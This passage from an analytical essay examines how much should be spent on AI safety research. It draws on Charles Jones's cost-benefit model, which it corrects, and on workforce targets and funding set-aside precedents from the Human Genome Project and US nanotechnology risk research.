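In the paper's model, customers lose something under both choices, because slowing research delays better AI models and extra computing power. They lose less from slower research if finishing the most advanced AI model would increase their services by less than about 34%. Spending on safety early also works better in the model, since knowledge gained early reduces more of the later risk. In the main scenario, taking a limited amount of compute from customers, mostly early on, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. These numbers depend on assumed risks, but they show that the source and timing of safety funding matter as well as its share.

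### Working out a budget from the risk

Another approach is to ask how much it is worth paying to avoid the harm that AI might do. The economist Charles Jones took this approach in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), after seeing how much people had given up during the Covid-19 pandemic. He writes that the United States lost nearly 4% of GDP by limiting economic activity in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large.

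In his model, a typical person earns an income and decides what fraction x of it to spend on reducing the risk of extinction. The rest is for consumption. After T years, the risk strikes once. If people survive it, they enjoy the rest of their lives. The person should keep spending until another dollar on safety is worth no more than another dollar of consumption, and at that point

x / (1 − x) = η × δ × v.

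Here δ is the risk that remains, and η is the percentage by which it falls when spending rises by 1%. The last term, v, is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. American government agencies value a life at around $10 million, and consumption per person is about $56,000 a year, so v is about 180. With a risk of 1% and an η of 0.01, which Jones considers cautious, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%, so the person should spend about 1.8% of income.

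This is only a rough calculation, because δ and η themselves change with spending. The full model therefore needs a formula for how money reduces risk:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀(1 − ξ)^(xT).

The baseline assumes a 1% risk without any spending and ten years to prepare. It also assumes that money can remove at most half of the risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. It places no value on future generations. Under these assumptions, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

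| Change from the baseline | Best spending, % of GDP a year | Remaining risk, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8 | 0.67 |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39 |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2 | 1.20 |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9 | 0.93 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 | 0.57 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78 |
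| Twenty years to prepare | 10.2 | 0.62 |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5 | 0.56 |

If safety spending becomes more effective, the best amount to spend can fall as well as rise. It isn't worth giving up much for spending that does very little, but people also need less of it when it does a great deal.

Jones also ran ten million simulations with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges, including risks from 0% to 2%. The optimal level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the simulations. It was zero in 33%, mostly those where the risk was low and money did little to reduce it.

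However, the results in this version of the paper, from March 2025, are hard to reconcile with the $10 million it uses as the value of a life. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years costs 1.58 years' income, or about $88,000 at $56,000 a year. This spending lowers the risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The equation for the best level of spending seems to include ten years of risk reduction but only one year of cost.

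If the cost is counted in all ten years, the first dollar buys about 42 cents' worth of safety, so the baseline person should spend nothing. The same would be true in most of the simulations. Spending becomes worthwhile once the initial risk exceeds about 2.4%. At a 5% risk, the best amount is 8.3% of GDP. At a 10% risk, it is 15.8%, which is the figure Jones gives for a 1% risk.

So the case for a very large budget holds for people who think the risk over the next decade is 5% or 10%, but not for those who think it is 1%. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. In an article for Stanford's business school (Gilson, 2026), he said he couldn't give an exact number.

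Whatever the right inputs are, the model's result is a share of GDP and does not depend on the size of AI research. One per cent of American GDP is roughly $290 billion a year. If that much went to safety and all other AI research cost the same amount, safety's share would be 50%. If other AI research cost ten times as much, safety's share would be 9%, though the same safety spending would do the same good.

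The spending also doesn't have to go to research. The 4% of GDP that Americans gave up during the pandemic was mostly activity that didn't take place, and a company makes the same kind of sacrifice when it delays a profitable model. Jones ends by asking whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety research. Such a tax would tie the safety budget to the size of the AI industry, but as a way to raise money rather than an estimate of how much is needed.

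### Counting the people needed

A target can also be a number of people. Stephen McAleese, whose list of organisations Hilton used for his headcount, looked at comparable past problems and suggested that a few thousand full-time equivalents may be the minimum for AI safety. This target doesn't rise when hospitals buy more diagnostic software, and it is easy to compare with headcounts. If the minimum is 3,000 people, the 1,100 in the September 2025 estimate were a little over a third of that number. At 21% growth a year, the 600 technical staff alone would reach 3,000 in a little over eight years.

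Choosing comparable problems is difficult. People remember large projects that succeeded, and they know in hindsight how much work these took. Nobody knows how much work AI safety will take. In Cotton-Barratt's example of a problem of unknown difficulty, the solution might take from 100 to 1,000,000 researcher-years. A field of 3,000 people would finish within two weeks at the lower end and after more than 300 years at the upper end. The estimate is more useful as a warning that several hundred people may be too few than as a guide to when the field could stop growing.

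### The Human Genome Project's reserved budget

Governments have reserved part of a research budget before for problems that the research might cause. The Human Genome Project, which began in 1990, set money aside to study its ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI). James Watson, the biologist who led the project at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), chose to set aside 3–5% of the budget. He announced the set-aside on his own initiative when a reporter asked him a question at a press conference.

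According to the Department of Energy, which funded the project with NIH, both agencies reserved 3–5% of their annual genome budgets for this work. The project was projected to receive about $3 billion over 13 years, so the set-aside would total $90–150 million. Congress later made the commitment more formal. The programme now receives at least 5% of the National Human Genome Research Institute's spending on outside research, according to the institute's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024). It received $23.53 million in the 2023 fiscal year.

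A percentage that one man announced at a press conference has therefore supported a field for more than thirty years. NHGRI says its programme has produced a robust body of scholarship from many disciplines, but this is not an independent assessment.

The programme's influence on policy is less clear. An official NIH/DOE evaluation concluded that its central working group had far more responsibilities than any single body could handle. Benowitz reported in *Scientists Struggling With Concerns Raised By Genome Project Progress* that Paul Billings, then at Stanford, thought the programme had fallen short in creating a "regulatory arena". The set-aside paid scholars to study genetic testing but gave no one the power to regulate the tests. A similar share for AI safety would have the same limit, which would matter more if a lack of political will is already the main obstacle.

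The genome set-aside was also easier to administer than setting aside a third of all AI research for safety would be. It applied to a public programme with two funders and a known budget, and did not cover the companies that later sold genetic tests. The one-third proposal would have to cover companies, because they do most frontier AI research.

### Four counts of nanotechnology risk research

The closest precedent may be nanotechnology, which uses materials so small that they can behave in unfamiliar and possibly toxic ways. In 2001 the United States began to coordinate its nanotechnology research through the National Nanotechnology Initiative. Critics soon complained that too little of the money went to research on environmental, health and safety risks, and much of the dispute was about how to count that spending.

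The initiative reported that agencies had spent $37.7 million on these risks in the 2006 fiscal year, about 3% of the $1.3 billion total. Senators asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, to check this. GAO's *Nanotechnology* (2008) examined 119 projects that five agencies had classed as risk research and found that 22 of them, which cost about $7 million, were mainly about something else. Many of the 22 used nanotechnology to clean up pollution or detect hazardous chemicals.

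The agencies explained that the reporting system had no suitable category for such projects, and that nobody had told officials how to divide a project's cost between several topics. The auditors also found errors that made the total too low. For example, NIH research on using nanomaterials to deliver drugs would produce information about how these materials affect cells, but none of it was counted because safety wasn't its main purpose.

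The government later raised its estimate for 2006 to $68 million, according to Maynard (2008) in *U.S. nanotechnology risk research funding*. The Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies' *Europe Spends Nearly Twice as Much as U.S. on Nanotech Risk Research* assessed the projects the government had identified and put spending on those highly relevant to risk at only $13 million.

| Who counted | Risk research in 2006 | Share of $1.3 billion |
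|---|---|---|
| Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies | $13 million | 1% |
| GAO, without the 22 projects | about $31 million | 2.4% |
| Government, original figure | $37.7 million | 3% |
| Government, later figure | $68 million | 5% |

The highest of the four counts is five times the lowest, although all four cover the same year and the same government. The differences don't reflect any change in the research being done.

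By then, critics were asking for 10%. Denison (2007) told Congress that the official share was 3.5% for 2007 and 4.1% in the 2008 budget request. He said that Environmental Defense, an advocacy group, wanted at least 10% for risk research, not counting research on applications. In his testimony on *The National Nanotechnology Initiative Amendments Act of 2008*, Maynard (2008) also asked for at least 10%. Gordon (2008) reported in Nextgov that a draft House bill would have reserved that much.

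The president's council of science advisers (PCAST) disagreed. Its *Report to the President and Congress on the Second Assessment* (2008), as quoted by Technology Law Source (2008), called a fixed percentage "misguided" and warned that it might reduce research on beneficial uses. At an earlier hearing, the organisations responsible for the plan had said that the process was working well, while the non-governmental organisations had all wanted a higher priority for risk research (House Science Committee, 2008).

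Congress never imposed the 10%. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* records that bills to renew the programme failed in three Congresses. But reported spending on risk rose from about $38 million in 2006 to $90 million in 2010, or about 5% of the total, according to GAO (2012). The auditors again found mislabelling. In 18% of the 2010 projects they reviewed, it wasn't clear that the work was mainly about risk. Since this is close to the proportion they found for 2006, mislabelling probably doesn't explain the growth. The critics may have achieved part of what they wanted through public pressure, without a fixed share.

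### Would a fixed share lead to more safety research?

The officials who mislabelled nanotechnology projects had no quota to meet, so a company with a quota would have a stronger reason to mislabel its research. Suppose it has a research budget of $3 billion and spends $200 million of that on safety. To reach a third, it could spend another $800 million of the budget on safety. Or it could reclassify $800 million of work on making its chatbot more accurate, which customers want anyway. The company could plausibly defend the change, since robustness and honesty are both on Bengio and colleagues' list.

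A narrow definition helps, which is presumably why Denison excluded applications. But it also excludes useful work with another main purpose, like the NIH research on drug delivery. Auditors can check individual projects, as they did for nanotechnology. This would be harder for AI, because the nanotechnology auditors had only 119 projects to read, all from public agencies, while AI companies run far more experiments and keep most of them secret.

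A quota has one advantage in the compute model described above, which includes a regulator who must commit to constant shares before knowing how safety research works. In the cases the author tested, this lack of knowledge makes the outcome only slightly worse unless safety work also advances capabilities. That exception is a problem for quotas in AI, where much of the work that a company might relabel as safety also advances capabilities.

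### How fast can the field grow?

Even an honest company might not be able to spend a third of its research budget well on safety immediately. If safety research makes up 3% of its parent field, and that field stays the same size, safety research has to grow elevenfold to reach a third. At 21% growth a year, that takes between twelve and thirteen years, and longer if the parent field grows too. Trying to get there in two years would mean competing for the same few experienced supervisors and funding weaker projects.

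The problem is much greater for a budget on the scale Jones considers. Impatient_Longtermist (2025), in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, uses his results to argue that spending should rise more than a thousandfold. (An OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten.) Dividing $290 billion among the 1,100 people in the 2025 headcount would give each of them about $264 million a year. Jones's formula treats money as equally effective whether researchers receive it gradually or all at once.

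Nanotechnology spending grew more modestly, from $38 million to $90 million in four years. That is about 24% a year, slightly faster than the growth in technical safety staff. The auditors' findings don't show whether the later projects were as good as the earlier ones, but researchers at least found ways to spend the money.

Some kinds of spending don't require hiring enough staff first. Bengio and colleagues suggest prizes and advance market commitments, in which a funder promises to buy a product that meets certain requirements if somebody develops it. The funder pays only for success, and the promise may attract people who would never have applied for a safety job. Buying compute is also quicker than training supervisors, so safety's share of compute could rise faster than its share of staff. These possibilities weaken the objection to giving safety a third as a long-term goal, but they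 don't make it a sensible target for next year.

### Should the target depend on the size of AI research?

Setting the safety budget as a fixed share of research spending ties it to a total that may have little to do with safety. The nanotechnology budget was about $1.35 billion in 2007, and the request for 2008 was $1.45 billion. A rule that 10% must go to risk research would have raised that funding from $135 million to $145 million, even if no material had become more toxic or harder to test.

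Maynard had a better basis for part of his request. He identified what regulators and industry urgently needed to know and concluded that targeted research on those questions would take at least $50 million a year. That minimum was a third of the $150 million that his 10% would provide on a budget of $1.5 billion. The rest was for exploratory work, which he thought necessary because the urgent questions wouldn't cover problems that nobody had identified yet.

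A small share of a budget can also be a large amount of money. In 2006 the National Science Foundation spent only 6% of its nanotechnology budget on risk research, but this came to $21 million, more than half of the reported total. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health spent its entire nanotechnology budget on risks, which was $3.8 million. If every agency had been required to spend at least 10% on risks, the National Science Foundation would have fallen short despite being the largest funder of risk research.

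A fixed share can still be useful when the aim is to bind competitors. A company that moves a third of its research budget to safety may fall behind rivals that don't. If all of them accept the same share, each gives up something in proportion to its size, and nobody has to agree on how much safety research the world needs. The amount also grows as the companies do, which helps if safety has to keep pace with capabilities. A third is easier to defend as an agreement between competitors than as an estimate of need. But the companies would have to agree on what counts as research spending, since any of them could lower its obligation by reclassifying research costs as product development.

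### Almost every cause is underfunded

People who work on a problem nearly always think it needs more money, and economists can often supply a calculation to support them. Jones points out that his framework could also apply to asteroids or climate change. In an earlier model, he and two colleagues estimated that Americans would have paid 28% of GDP to avoid the deaths from Covid-19. Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, without giving special weight to future generations, implies that governments should spend much more on preventing nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters.

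Such targets can't be added together. If four risks each called for 15.8% of GDP, they would take 63% of it. Each target is calculated as if people spent nothing on the other risks. After paying for one risk, people have 84% of their income left, so another dollar of consumption is worth 41% more to them under the preferences in Jones's model. Each later risk should therefore get less than it would on its own.

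So it isn't enough to show that AI safety falls short of its ideal budget. A funder also needs to know how far other causes fall short of theirs. Under logarithmic returns, there is a simple way to compare them. If the ideal budget is the one at which the last dollar does exactly a dollar's worth of good, then the next dollar does

ideal budget / current budget

dollars' worth of good. A cause with half its ideal budget returns $2 on the next dollar, and a cause with a tenth of its ideal returns $10. Both are underfunded, but money should go to the second until the ratios are equal.

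This gives a shortfall some meaning, provided the same method sets the ideal for every cause. A target of a third of AI research can't serve as that ideal, because malaria and nuclear war have no equivalent target. A calculation like Jones's can be used for every cause, but its result for AI depends heavily on the estimated risk. If the cost is counted in full and his other baseline inputs stay the same, the ideal budget is zero for an estimated risk of 2% and about a twelfth of GDP for an estimated risk of 5%.
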